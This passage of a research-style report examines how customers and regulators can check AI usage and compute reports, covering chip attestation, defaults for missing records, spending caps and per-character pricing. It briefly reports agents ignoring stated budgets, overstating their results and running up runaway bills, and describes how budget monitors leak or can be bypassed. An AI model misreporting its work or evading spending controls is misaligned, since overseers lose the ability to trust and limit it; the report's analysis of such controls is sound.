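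None of this is ready for regulators. Ansari rates metering on the chip, attested workloads and flexible guarantees as requiring research and development, the third of four levels of readiness. The rating for attested workloads rests partly on the outdated belief that protection stops at a single chip. Protection now extends to 72 chips, but that doesn't provide compute metering or show that the hardware can withstand a hostile owner. NVIDIA's H100 chips already have counters for arithmetic operations, but NVIDIA designed them for finding faults, and software with access to the chip's firmware can reach them.

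Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If serious work had begun in April 2026, the chips would be widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

### Trust moves to the chip maker

Attestation still requires trusting a company. NVIDIA puts a secret signing key into each chip during manufacture, and its online service checks the resulting attestations. A customer who distrusts a model provider may gladly rely on NVIDIA instead, because NVIDIA has no direct interest in that customer's token bill. But a government might not accept evidence from chips designed by a company in a rival country.

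Hardware security is also a reason for caution, since Baker and colleagues describe its record as mixed at best. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Software updates can fix some flaws, but others are permanent parts of the chip. Baker and colleagues roughly calculate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

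Petrie and colleagues answer the objection about trust by proposing a fully open-source design and a supply chain that all the parties monitor. Baker and colleagues also consider separate measuring devices, which a regulator could obtain from suppliers it trusts. Ansari argues for a lower standard, in which tampering leaves visible evidence even if the hardware can't prevent it. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

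This objection matters more when someone has more to gain by defeating the protection. Breaking into a processor to add 50 dollars to one invoice would make little sense, but a large provider could use the same method on millions of invoices, and a state trying to hide a prohibited training run would have far more to gain. Existing hardware may therefore be secure enough for ordinary billing disputes even if it is not yet secure enough for a treaty.

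### Evidence that nobody submits

TokenProv's guarantees apply only to calls for which somebody supplies evidence. Du and colleagues tested collusion between parties. When the broker and provider submitted false evidence together, the auditor rejected it in all 500 trials because a handoff between the harness and the broker contradicted it. When the harness and broker hid a call together, the auditor accepted the records in all 500 trials, as it did when all three parties produced a consistent false history.

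A customer that runs the harness on its own machines has an independent record of every call the agent sent through it. But if one vendor supplies both the agent and the gateway, that vendor can hide calls. The customer could reduce this risk by recording network traffic itself.

Du and colleagues treat missing evidence as a separate outcome. If a party does not supply a required record by the deadline, the audit is incomplete, and the customer has no proof of fraud. Unless the contract counts a missing record as an overcharge, a provider is better off withholding any record that would reveal one.

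Certificates can account for all the work on the data-centre chips a regulator knows about, and location attestation could help confirm where those chips are. But a hidden cluster would produce no certificates, so its computation would go unrecorded.

### Why a provider would agree

Model providers have little reason to adopt any of this voluntarily. They would have to change their systems, store more data and accept slightly slower service, and dishonest providers would also lose revenue. Most of the benefit would go to customers. Guo and colleagues note that only some NVIDIA chips support protected execution, so providers that use Google's or Amazon's AI chips would need costly redesigns.

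An honest provider might see an advantage in proving that its bills are accurate, particularly if large customers demanded it. Du and colleagues' measurements suggest that signed receipts add little enough overhead for a big customer to require them in a contract today. The receipts would at least stop a broker from changing the price list, reusing a receipt or hiding a call that the customer's own harness had sent.

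The necessary hardware may also spread because companies already buy confidential computing to protect their data and models. NVIDIA names Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices, among the services that will use it. The same chips could run an attested token counter at little extra cost. But a provider can protect its customers' data without installing a counter, and NVIDIA warns that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself". Until providers issue signed receipts, a customer with no usage data for 10 interrupted calls still has to decide what usage to record.

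## The case for charging missing data at a high default

The 190 reported calls cost 57 dollars, an average of 30 cents each, and the customer has to choose a figure for the other 10. The total is 57 dollars if it books them at zero and 60 dollars if it books them at the average. The customer can also calculate the most each call could have cost and book that amount. If every call sent 50,000 input tokens at 2 dollars per million and could produce at most 110,000 output tokens at 10 dollars per million, the maximum is 10 cents plus 1.10 dollars, or 1.20 dollars a call. The total is then 69 dollars.

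Someone who favours a high default would book $69 and lower it when the real figures arrive. The customer can't reconstruct the missing counts, but the provider can look them up in its logs, and a high provisional figure gives the parties a reason to retrieve them. The rule needs no auditor, second meter or special chip. It also closes a gap in audits and signed receipts, which achieve little if a party can withhold an unfavourable record without penalty.

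### Why silence should count against a seller

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considers a seller of closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, and the buyer can count them after the sale at no cost. The seller can't lie, but may say nothing or make a vague claim.

A seller with 100 apples would say so to get the full price, so a buyer should expect an unlabelled box to hold fewer. A seller with 99 would then do better by labelling the box too, as would one with 98, and so on down to the emptiest box. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman's buyer ends up treating an unlabelled box as empty. The buyer also takes "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying seven.

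Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer assumes that any withheld fact is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

This argument requires that the seller has the information and that the buyer can tell when something is missing. AI usage data only partly meets these conditions. A gateway can detect missing reports for individual calls, since it can record 200 calls and only 190 usage reports. Missing reports can't be detected this way under the EU's compute threshold, because a developer that hides a large training run and one that never had one both file nothing. The argument also assumes that whatever the seller discloses is true, so a default for missing reports does nothing about a provider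 that reports 3,000 reasoning tokens after generating 1,000.

Milgrom also notes that if the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman picks the most favourable ones. The relying party should therefore decide which fields a complete usage report must contain, and treat a report without them as missing.

People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. *When Public Signals Backfire* reports another experiment, in which senders disclosed less when a public signal about them was favourable, because receivers then thought better of silence. A well-regarded AI provider might benefit from silence in the same way. If a contract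 or law fixes the default in advance, nobody has to judge what a particular silence means.

### A charge that rises as clean firms come forward

In *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2023) design a tax that relies on unravelling. They consider a government that knows an industry's total emissions but not each firm's. A firm can pay to certify its emissions and be taxed on the certified amount. A firm without a certificate is taxed on the average emissions of uncertified firms, which the government finds by subtracting certified emissions from the total.

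Suppose six plants with equal output emit 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 tonnes, the tax is 1 dollar per tonne, and the plants don't change their production. The table shows three rounds, first with free certificates and then with certificates that cost 12 dollars.

| Round | Default charge, free certificates | Plants that certify | Default charge, 12-dollar certificates | Plants that certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
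| 1 | 35 dollars | 10, 20 and 30 tonnes | 35 dollars | 10 and 20 tonnes |
| 2 | 50 dollars | 40 tonnes | 45 dollars | 30 tonnes |
| 3 | 55 dollars | 50 tonnes | 50 dollars | None |

If certificates are free, only the 60-tonne plant is still without one after the third round, and the government can calculate its emissions by subtraction. The process stops earlier if certificates cost 12 dollars, because the 40-tonne plant would pay 52 dollars with a certificate and 50 without one. It therefore stays silent and pays 10 dollars more than it would on its true emissions, while the 60-tonne plant pays 10 dollars less.

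In this simplified version, a firm certifies only if

$$\tau e + F < \tau \bar{e}$$

where $\tau$ is the tax per tonne, $e$ the firm's own emissions, $F$ the cost of a certificate and $\bar{e}$ the average among uncertified firms. Unravelling stops once the cleanest silent firm is no more than $F/\tau$ below that average.

A mark-up on the average can restart the process. If the government adds 30 percent, the default charge in the third round rises from 50 to 65 dollars, and the 40-tonne and 50-tonne plants certify for 52 and 62 dollars. The last plant then faces a charge of 78 dollars and certifies for 72. If the government adds only 10 percent, the 40-tonne plant certifies and the process stops again.

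However, Cicala and colleagues find that when certificates cost money, too many firms buy them, because a firm that certifies cuts its own tax and raises the charge on the others, while the certificate uses up real resources. In their model, the government should therefore charge a fee for certification, which discourages it, whereas a mark-up encourages it. But they are looking for the policy with the greatest overall benefit, and a regulator that must know whether a particular company is above a threshold has reason to accept higher reporting costs.

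Their simulations suggest that the method works best where firms' emissions differ widely and firms can't avoid the tax by going elsewhere. For new oil and gas wells in the Permian basin in Texas and New Mexico, a tax based on average emissions would cut methane by about 4 percent. A tax on each well's emissions would cut it by about 80 percent in their approximation and 54 percent in their exact calculation. Cicala and colleagues expect voluntary certification to unravel completely there, which would have the same effect as taxing every well's emissions.

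Brazilian steel was a harder case, because dirty mills could avoid the tax by selling at home while certified mills exported to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Without a certification fee, the scheme achieved 58.4 percent of the possible gain, less than the 58.9 percent from an ordinary border charge. With the best fee, it achieved 71.5 percent. AI providers with poor records might likewise turn to customers who don't ask to see records.

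### Rules that already charge for missing readings

American power plants have worked under a graduated default since the 1990s. Under eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, a plant must enter a substitute value for every hour without a valid reading. The value depends on the length of the gap and on monitor availability, the share of operating hours with valid data. eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* normally measures that share over the plant's last 8,760 operating hours, or one year of continuous running. Availability falls to 95 percent with 438 missing hours and to 80 percent with 1,752.

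The table gives the substitutes for sulphur dioxide. The 90th percentile is the level that only a tenth of the readings exceed.

| Monitor availability | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after | The higher of that average and the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 90 to below 95 percent | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours just before and after | The higher of that average and the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
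| 80 to below 90 percent | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80 percent | Maximum potential concentration | Maximum potential concentration |

The maximum potential concentration depends on the fuel's sulphur content, not on past readings. The same availability bands apply to nitrogen oxides and gas flow, but plants generally look back over 2,160 valid hours at a similar output.

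Suppose a plant's readings are about 200 parts per million on either side of a 30-hour gap. The 90th percentile of its readings is 260, the 95th is 280 and the highest recent reading is 340, while the maximum potential concentration is 900. The plant would enter one of these four values for each missing hour, with higher values applying as the monitor's availability falls. The penalty is therefore small for a rare fault but very large for a monitor that fails for more than a fifth of the year.

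The rules are milder for new monitors. Until a plant's sulphur dioxide monitor has recorded 720 valid hours, eCFR's *Initial missing data procedures* allow the plant to fill a gap of any length with the average of the neighbouring hours. If the plant has no earlier readings, it must use the maximum potential concentration. Plants with pollution controls can also use a lower substitute if they demonstrate that the controls worked properly during the gap.

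A customer could accept similar secondary evidence about an interrupted call. If the call's duration limits its output to about 1,500 tokens, as in the earlier 10-second example, it cost at most 11.5 cents at the prices above instead of $1.20. The customer would first have to rule out parallel reasoning and know that the provider stops generating when the connection breaks.

The EU's carbon border levy charges importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel and cement. Importers without verified figures from the producer can use default values. For most goods, the EU raises the default by 10 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028. In the draft rules that Cicala and colleagues describe, the default before this mark-up is the product's average emissions in the exporting country.

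Cicala and colleagues put average emissions from Brazilian steel at 1.71 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne. If the EU used that figure, the default with mark-up would be 1.88 tonnes in 2026, 2.05 in 2027 and 2.22 from 2028. A mill that emits 2.10 tonnes would gain by not reporting its emissions in the first two years but lose by it from 2028. A national average doesn't rise as clean mills certify, so the incentive to report has to come from the growing mark-up instead of from unravelling, as it does in the tax model.

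The EU's emissions trading system requires plants to hand over an allowance for each tonne they emit. Operators must fill gaps in their data with conservative estimates that don't understate the year's emissions, but the system sets no fixed percentage of this kind. If an operator files no verified report, the authority makes a conservative estimate itself.

When a utility company has no meter reading, it usually bills for the likely amount, estimated from the customer's past consumption, rather than a high default. This works because the meter keeps a running total. If the company bills a household for 300 kilowatt-hours in a month when it used 350, the next actual reading will include the missing 50. Households also cause few of the gaps, so a high default would overcharge many people who weren't hiding anything.

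A usage report normally covers a single call, so later reports don't include usage that an earlier one left out. Providers could fix this by returning a running total for each customer key with each call's count. The next successful report would then include the usage from a call whose own report never arrived, and the customer would need the default only until then. Customers would still be relying on the provider's own figure for the running total.

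### Which way to err

The cautious substitute for missing data is sometimes a low value. Power plants measure oxygen in their exhaust gas to help calculate how much fuel energy they burned, and a lower oxygen reading leads to a higher result. For longer gaps in that data, the American rules therefore require low substitutes, down to the minimum potential concentration. The relying party has to work out which error would benefit the party that could have supplied the data, and choose a substitute that errs in the other direction.

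The customer should record what it budgets for unreported calls separately from what it pays for them. The agent's budget should show 69 dollars, so that the cap still holds if the provider charges for the 10 unreported calls. But the customer should pay only 57 dollars until the provider documents the rest. Medicare's contractors apply the same principle when they treat a claim without records as an overpayment. If the provider later shows that the 10 calls cost 4 dollars, the customer pays 61 dollars in total and returns 8 dollars to the agent's budget.

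Withholding payment makes sense only if the seller could have kept the record. If the customer's outdated software dropped the usage data and the provider can still produce it, the customer owes the money. If a broker lost the data, the broker should bear the cost.

For training compute, a regulator has to guard against figures that are too low. A high-default rule would use the upper end of the EU's 30 percent error margin, so a developer that estimated $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would count as over the threshold unless its logs supported a lower figure.

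The regulator could treat missing utilisation records in the same way. Suppose it learns from a cloud company that the 25,000 chips in the earlier training example ran for 12 days. It would presume that they ran at full speed and performed about $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. No real training run reaches full speed, so the developer would have good reason to share its logs. The regulator would still have to know about the chips. A wrong presumption could also impose expensive duties on a developer below the threshold, so the rule would need to include a quick way to rebut it.

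### How much caution costs

If the customer followed the American power-plant rules, it would treat the 10 missing calls more mildly. It has reports for 190 of 200 calls, an availability of exactly 95 percent, which puts it in the mildest band. It would fill isolated gaps with the average of neighbouring calls, for a total of about 60 dollars. With only 150 reports, availability would be 75 percent and it would charge each missing call at the ceiling. The reported calls would come to 45 dollars and the 50 missing calls would add 60 dollars, so the agent would exceed its 100-dollar budget on paper even if it had spent only about 60.

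The average is a sensible choice for a forecast, but it can be too low because long calls have more time to be interrupted. Suppose half of an agent's calls cost 10 cents and half cost 50, and the chance of an interruption is proportional to cost. Five-sixths of the interrupted calls would then be expensive, and their average cost would be 43 cents instead of 30. If users cancel many calls soon after starting them, the average is too high instead. A cap that must never be exceeded requires charging missing calls at the ceiling.

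The budgeting software that Khan tested already works roughly this way, since it keeps the whole reservation if a call fails. But it has no protection when a cancelled call returns an incomplete but normal-looking usage figure. Khan also warns that an ordinary output limit may not cover hidden reasoning, so the $1.20 ceiling is reliable only if the customer can also limit reasoning through the provider's settings.

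The software's standard, or static, estimates reserved a median of 2.51 times the actual cost across 5,190 calls, while an adaptive version reserves a median of 2.11 times. Comparing the adaptive median with the range of four to six times given for static estimates overstates the improvement, because some calls with very large reservations raised the static mean to 6.20 times the actual cost.

Better estimates are possible but slow. Counting tokens with the provider's tokenizer before each call lowers the reservation to about 1.0 to 1.1 times the cost, but takes roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. For an agent that makes 200 calls one after another, this adds three to six minutes.

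Part of the excess comes from a deliberate safety margin. On one workload, Khan multiplied the estimate by factors from 1 to 3 and found no overspending at any of them, so the margin was not needed there. As the factor rose, the share of the reserved money that the calls used fell from about 60 to 30 percent. But with complicated tool descriptions, the unadjusted estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88, so a margin of 2 has some justification.

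High reservations tie up money for customers who pay in advance. Khan calculates that 1,000 sessions a day, averaging 50 cents each, would need $3,000 a day in reservations to cover $500 of usage. Customers who pay afterwards avoid this problem, but their agents may still turn down work that the budget could have covered.

One of Khan's tests shows this on a small scale. Three agents sharing a budget of 60 units each tried to make a call at the same time. Each call used 23 units, so the budget could have covered two. The software estimated 31 units per call and allowed only one, because two reservations would have needed 62. In a larger test with 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents, it allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, with about 4 cents spent. The remaining money would have covered about five more tasks.

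### Small firms, low defaults and deliberate gaps

A high default hurts small, honest firms most because the cost of proof doesn't shrink with the size of the business. In the tax example, a plant a tenth the size of the cleanest one emits 1 tonne and pays a default charge of 3.50 dollars in the first round. If it proved its emissions, it would pay 13 dollars, which is 12 for the certificate and 1 in tax. It therefore stays silent and pays three and a half times the tax on its real emissions.

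This is a strong objection to charging small providers for failing to produce expensive evidence, such as attestations from special chips. It is much weaker for ordinary usage reports, which providers already generate for billing and can retrieve cheaply. A customer could reasonably apply the high default to missing reports while exempting small providers from attestation. The customer should also allow time to correct a gap, since a provider may need several days to recover records after a fault.

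Some uncertainty may not be worth penalising. *Pricing Monitoring Uncertainty in Climate Policy* (2016) models companies that maximise profit and finds that, under the simplest assumptions, a regulator has no interest in reducing monitoring uncertainty. Errors in both directions can cancel out across many companies. This changes when companies know more than the regulator, because those that benefit from an error can exploit it. A high default is therefore easier to justify for missing data that one party could supply than for random error that nobody can remove.

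A default that is too low lets heavy users hide their consumption by not reporting it. Suppose an agent vendor must keep within a customer's budget and a missing report counts as 30 cents. The vendor then gains 4.70 dollars of room in the budget by withholding the report for a 5-dollar call. Even if the default is set at the 90th percentile of call costs, one call in ten costs more than the default, and a dishonest vendor would want to withhold those reports. If the default is the most a call can cost, the vendor never gains by withholding a report.

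Power plant operators can also create gaps deliberately. An operator that expected two unusually dirty hours could switch off the monitor and have the gap filled with the average of the cleaner hours on either side. The substitution rule alone would not penalize this while the monitor's availability stayed at 95 percent or more. The availability bands limit how often the operator could repeat it, but an inspector would have to examine maintenance records to distinguish a staged fault from a real one. Averages are therefore suitable for filling accidental gaps, but a ceiling is more suitable when the reporting party can create the gap.

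A ceiling creates a different problem when something other than the agent causes the gap. Suppose a network fault removes the usage report for every second call. Each pair of calls then uses 1.50 dollars of the budget, 30 cents for the reported call and 1.20 dollars for the unreported one. The 100-dollar budget runs out after about 133 calls, although they probably cost about 40 dollars. An attacker who could interrupt connections could stop the agent in the same way. The cap would have worked as intended, but the website repair would be unfinished, and the customer would have to decide whether to release more money without knowing how much the agent had spent.

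## The case for limits and prices that do not depend on usage reports

A customer can also limit the harm from a wrong usage report by capping what the agent can spend. If the agent can draw on 100 dollars and has no other way to pay, the customer loses at most 100 dollars, whether the 10 interrupted calls cost 3 dollars or 12 and whether or not the other 190 reports are accurate.

Limits and prices that do not depend on usage reports work even when reports are false, missing or late. The customer knows the worst case before the work begins, and nobody has to detect or prove false reporting. The drawback is that an agent will sometimes stop early, or the customer will sometimes pay for more work than the job took.

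### Five limits and what each guarantees

A prepaid balance limits the loss to the money in the account. The customer trusts the provider to refuse calls once the money is gone, but an inflated usage report can only drain the balance faster. The customer also doesn't need an estimate for interrupted calls, because the provider deducts whatever it charges for them. Anthropic doesn't charge for failed requests but does charge if the customer's software disconnects from a request that was on track to succeed.

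A prepaid balance can fall below zero. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* warns customers not to rely on the balance as an instant cutoff, because access may continue for a while after the credits run out. OpenAI deducts the excess from the next purchase. It also turns on automatic reloading by default during setup, which removes the limit unless the customer caps the reloads. A customer who starts with 100 dollars and allows 500 dollars of reloads a month could lose 600 dollars in the first month. A shared balance also allows one runaway agent to halt all the others. According to Google's *Billing* page for its Gemini models, every key in every project on an account stops working when the balance reaches zero.

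For purchases, the customer can issue single-use payment mandates. Each authorises one payment to a named seller, up to a stated amount and before a stated date. An agent with five unused mandates for 40 dollars each can spend at most 200 dollars, however it describes its purchases, though it can still buy the wrong thing. The customer relies on the bank or card company to reject a second charge or one above the limit, and must make sure the agent can't issue mandates to itself.

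A fixed price per finished task shifts the risk of high token use from the customer to the vendor. If the website repair costs 2 dollars, the customer loses at most 2 dollars on it, however many tokens the agent uses. Because token use on the same task can vary thirtyfold, the vendor will charge extra for taking on that risk. The vendor also gains by using a cheaper model or testing less, so the customer has to trust whoever decides that the task is finished. If the agent decides, the customer relies on the agent's report of its results instead of its report of its token use, and agents often overstate their results. Tests that the customer writes and runs are safer.

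Rate limits cap the number of calls or actions in a given time. The customer's own gateway can count these, so the limit needs no report from the provider. At 60 calls an hour and a maximum of 1.20 dollars per call, an agent can spend at most 72 dollars an hour, or 1,728 dollars a day, provided that the maximum is right. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up a bill of 47,000 dollars, or about 178 dollars an hour. A rate limit that slowed them to a tenth of that speed would have given someone more time to notice, but they could still have spent 4,700 dollars in the same 11 days.

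Finally, software can check each action against a list of permissions before the agent carries it out. If the rules allow five refunds a day of up to 20 dollars each, the agent can't refund more than 100 dollars a day. The rules can forbid actions with no obvious maximum loss, such as deleting a database, or require a person's approval for them. The check must be based on the actual action, not the agent's description of it, and the agent must have no way to bypass the check. Ways to bypass a control are easy to overlook. Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents*, a guide from a cloud data company, shows customers how to revoke access to an agent when its budget runs out, but warns that users may still have access through another role.

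### Why many caps leak

Most spending caps compare the recorded total with the limit before each call. Because the token count arrives only after a call ends, a cap can't stop the call that exceeds the budget, only the calls after it. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

Cloudflare warns users of its gateway, on its *Spend limits* page, that simultaneous calls make the overrun larger. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its hard spend limits, which block requests. Its spend alerts only send a notification and do not stop the agent.

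Billing delays are often a bigger problem. When Google introduced spending caps for Gemini projects, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) gave the delay as about 10 minutes and said users must pay for any overrun in that time. Snowflake may take up to eight hours to enforce an agent's budget, or up to two hours with a faster option. AWS typically updates its budget information every 8 to 12 hours, and there is a further delay between use and billing.

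Suppose 20 agents each spend 30 cents a minute, or 6 dollars a minute in total. The table shows what they could spend during each delay.

| Control | Delay | Spending during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Google project cap | About 10 minutes | 60 dollars |
| Snowflake budget, faster option | Up to 2 hours | 720 dollars |
| Snowflake budget, standard | Up to 8 hours | 2,880 dollars |
| AWS budget update | 12 hours | 4,320 dollars |

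A rate limit can put a ceiling on this leak. Let $B$ be the cap, $m$ the most a call can cost, $k$ the number of calls that can run at once, $q$ the number allowed to start per hour, and $D$ the delay in hours before a finished call appears in the total. Then

$$\text{total spending} \le B + (k + qD)\,m$$

Suppose a customer sets a cap of 100 dollars and allows three simultaneous calls and 60 calls an hour, each costing at most 1.20 dollars. With a 10-minute delay, spending can't exceed 100 + (3 + 10) × 1.20 = 115.60 dollars. A customer who can't afford more than 100 dollars should set the cap at 84.40 dollars. This guarantee holds only if the recorded charges are no lower than the eventual bill.

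Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* also advises customers to set the cap slightly below their real limit. Because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear, Google Cloud usually enforces these caps using quick estimates at list prices, so a cap takes effect early for customers with discounts. With 20 percent off, a 100-dollar cap takes effect at about 80 dollars of real spending. But requests already under way still finish. If someone lifts the cap by hand, it won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount.

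Some usage never counts toward the budget. If a request starts in Snowflake's CoWork product and then calls an agent, Snowflake attributes the cost to CoWork, so a budget that covers only the agent doesn't include it.

### Telling an agent its budget and stopping it from outside

Ye and Tan distinguish two ways of enforcing a limit. In soft enforcement, the software shows the agent its remaining budget, and the agent is expected to limit its own use. In hard enforcement, a program outside the agent checks consumption after every action and halts the agent when it reaches the limit. Soft enforcement lets an agent with little budget left write a short answer instead of losing its work halfway through, but the agent may also ignore the limit. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight budgets stated in their instructions.

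Hard enforcement doesn't need the agent's cooperation, though it may still need a usage report. A monitor that stops an agent at 50,000 tokens gets the token count from the provider. If it instead stops the agent after three rounds of work or 10 minutes, it can count the rounds or track the time itself.

Ye and Tan tested both methods together on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another testing it. The limited agents had 50,000 tokens and three rounds per problem, and were told what remained. The others had six rounds and no token limit. Average use fell by 90 percent, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, while the share of problems solved fell from 60.0 to 52.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

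This saving must have come from the lower limit on rounds, the budget messages or both. The token cap can't explain it, because the limited runs varied so little that none could have reached 50,000 tokens. The experiment can't separate the effects of the round limit and the messages, but of the two, at least the round limit works without any usage report.

The agent that used 56,000 tokens was in another experiment, in which three agents shared a budget of 100,000. Ye and Tan report no violations of their rule that the agents' allocations must not add up to more than the total, but the rule does not cover how much the agents use. They suggest keeping 10 to 15 percent of a shared budget in reserve, which would be 10,000 to 15,000 tokens here, slightly less than this agent's overrun.

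### Several agents sharing one budget

In Khan's test with three agents sharing a budget of 60 units, a cautious program let only one agent make a call. The test also included a careless version, in which each agent checked the shared total, made its call and then recorded its usage. All three checked before any had recorded anything, so all three went ahead. Each call used 23 units, so together they used 69 and exceeded the budget in all 30 runs.

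The cautious version used a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the total and reserve money. It never exceeded the budget in 30 runs. Dividing the budget among the agents beforehand also prevents overspending, but it can leave each share too small to use. When each agent had 20 units, none of them started, because a call was estimated to need 31. With a total budget of 100, each had 33, and all three finished, spending 69 in total.

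Khan's own software goes further by using a feature of the Rust programming language that stops code from compiling if it copies a budget or spends one that has already been divided. This protects against forgetting the lock, but Khan found that a correctly locked counter in Python enforced the cap just as well.

Khan built the test to produce the fault, and its runs were nearly identical, so the 30 failures are closer to one demonstration than to 30 independent ones. The careless version was safe whenever the budget could cover all three calls. But the mistake does occur in practice, since 11 of the 110 entries in Khan's catalogue concern budgets that go wrong when agents delegate work. Khan's safeguard covers only agents within one program, so agents on several machines need a shared service that grants reservations.

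### Paying by the character

A different pricing rule can remove one reason to misreport. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) note that the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. A model may produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. If it doubled all its token counts this way, it could advertise half its competitor's price per token and earn the same from each answer.

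The customer can recount the tokens with the provider's published tokenizer, but that gives only the standard way of splitting the text. Models sometimes produce the same word from different tokens, so a small difference between the two counts doesn't prove that the provider padded its count.

Artola Velasco and colleagues ask which prices would give the provider nothing to gain. They consider additive pricing, in which each token has a price and the customer pays the sum. If two divisions of "Damascus" had different prices, a provider whose model had produced the cheaper one would gain by reporting the dearer one. Every division must therefore cost the same. One possible division is letter by letter, because tokenizers normally include single characters as tokens. The price of any text must then equal the sum of the prices of its characters:

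$$r(\text{text}) = \sum_{\sigma} n_\sigma \, r(\sigma)$$

Here $n_\sigma$ is the number of times character $\sigma$ occurs and $r(\sigma)$ is its price. If all characters have the same price, the only remaining rule is a fixed price per character. A flat price for a whole task also removes the incentive, but it isn't additive, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

A provider that switched to charging per character would keep its average profit margin by multiplying its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. At 10 dollars per million tokens and one token for every four characters, the new price is 2.50 dollars per million characters. A million repetitions of "Damascus" contain 8 million characters and cost 20 dollars, the same as an accurate bill for 2 million tokens and half of the padded bill.

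The drawback is that providers' costs still depend on tokens. In simulations with a small Llama model, between 92.4 and 94.1 percent of answers remained profitable, depending on the provider's original margin. The unprofitable ones had fewer characters per token than average, as answers in languages other than English often do. Providers might charge more for those languages or be less willing to serve them.

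The gain from false tokenization may also be modest if customers can check whether a reported division into tokens is plausible. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible division is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. With their shortcut, a provider could still overcharge users of the same Llama model by up to 11.2 percent under a loose plausibility test, but by only 0.28 percent under a strict one. Both figures come from a setting that makes the model's word choices unusually varied.

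Charging by the character does not solve the problem of hidden reasoning. A customer can count the characters in a visible answer, but must take the provider's word for the amount of hidden text, whether the bill lists 12,000 characters or 3,000 tokens. Per-character pricing also does not stop a provider from making its model write more than necessary.

A provider could charge for visible characters only and include the reasoning in the price. In the earlier example of 3,000 hidden tokens and 300 visible ones, it would have to charge 27.50 dollars per million characters instead of 2.50 to earn the same amount. Customers with easy questions would subsidise those with hard ones, and the provider would profit from reducing the model's reasoning, which could make the answers worse. On 50 logic puzzles, Ye and Tan's agents were right 86 percent of the time with medium reasoning effort and 70 percent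 without extended reasoning, although they also had less time without it.

### Duties that do not depend on compute

Regulators can make a false compute figure less harmful by basing duties on a company's revenue or a model's capabilities. Revenue is easier to check because auditors and tax authorities already examine company accounts. A developer that understated its revenue to avoid an AI law would usually have to show the same low figure to investors it wants to impress. California's SB 53 already has a revenue test, but applies it only to developers above its compute threshold.

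The best objection is that revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up with 2 billion dollars from investors could train a very capable model before it sold anything, while a large retailer might come under the law because of a harmless model for managing stock. A law could count spending on AI research instead, but the company would then decide which expenses to call AI research.

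A capability test measures something closer to what these laws are meant to control. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so a fixed compute threshold misses increasingly capable models. An outside evaluator can also test a model without seeing the developer's training logs.

But capability tests come too late to trigger some duties. Protection against theft, for example, matters before testing is finished, and a compute estimate can trigger that duty earlier. Test results also depend on the tools, time and number of attempts the evaluator allows. A developer that runs its own tests could stop after a weak result, and the regulator would again be relying on a self-report.

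A law can reduce these weaknesses by applying the same duties to any company that meets at least one of the tests, much as the EU can already designate capable models below its compute threshold. A developer that uses $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP but reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ would gain nothing from underreporting if evaluators found its model capable enough to qualify. Underreporting would still help a company that has no revenue yet and whose model no outsider has tested.

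## How often usage reports are wrong or missing

The drawbacks of tight caps and fixed prices are easier to accept if usage reports are often wrong. If nearly all reports are right, a customer can rely on them and check a few. Researchers have found many wrong bills from companies that resell access to models, but nobody has published an error rate for the companies that make the models.

A bill is a quantity multiplied by the price for a particular model, so the quantity, the price or the model can be wrong. Researchers have tested resellers on all three.

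### Do gateways charge their own prices?

Lin and colleagues ran the same 25-turn conversation five times with each model on 10 commercial gateways and compared the average charge with the expected cost. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, eight gateways charged the expected amount, one overcharged by 7.6 percent, and another by 62.8 percent. Some gateways also overcharged for other models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

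The expected cost was the gateway's published price multiplied by the number of tokens the gateway itself reported. The comparison therefore checks a gateway's arithmetic much better than its token counts. A gateway that doubled every token count and charged its published price per token would have passed. Lin and colleagues' tool can also recount tokens locally, but they did not use that recount to calculate these gaps.

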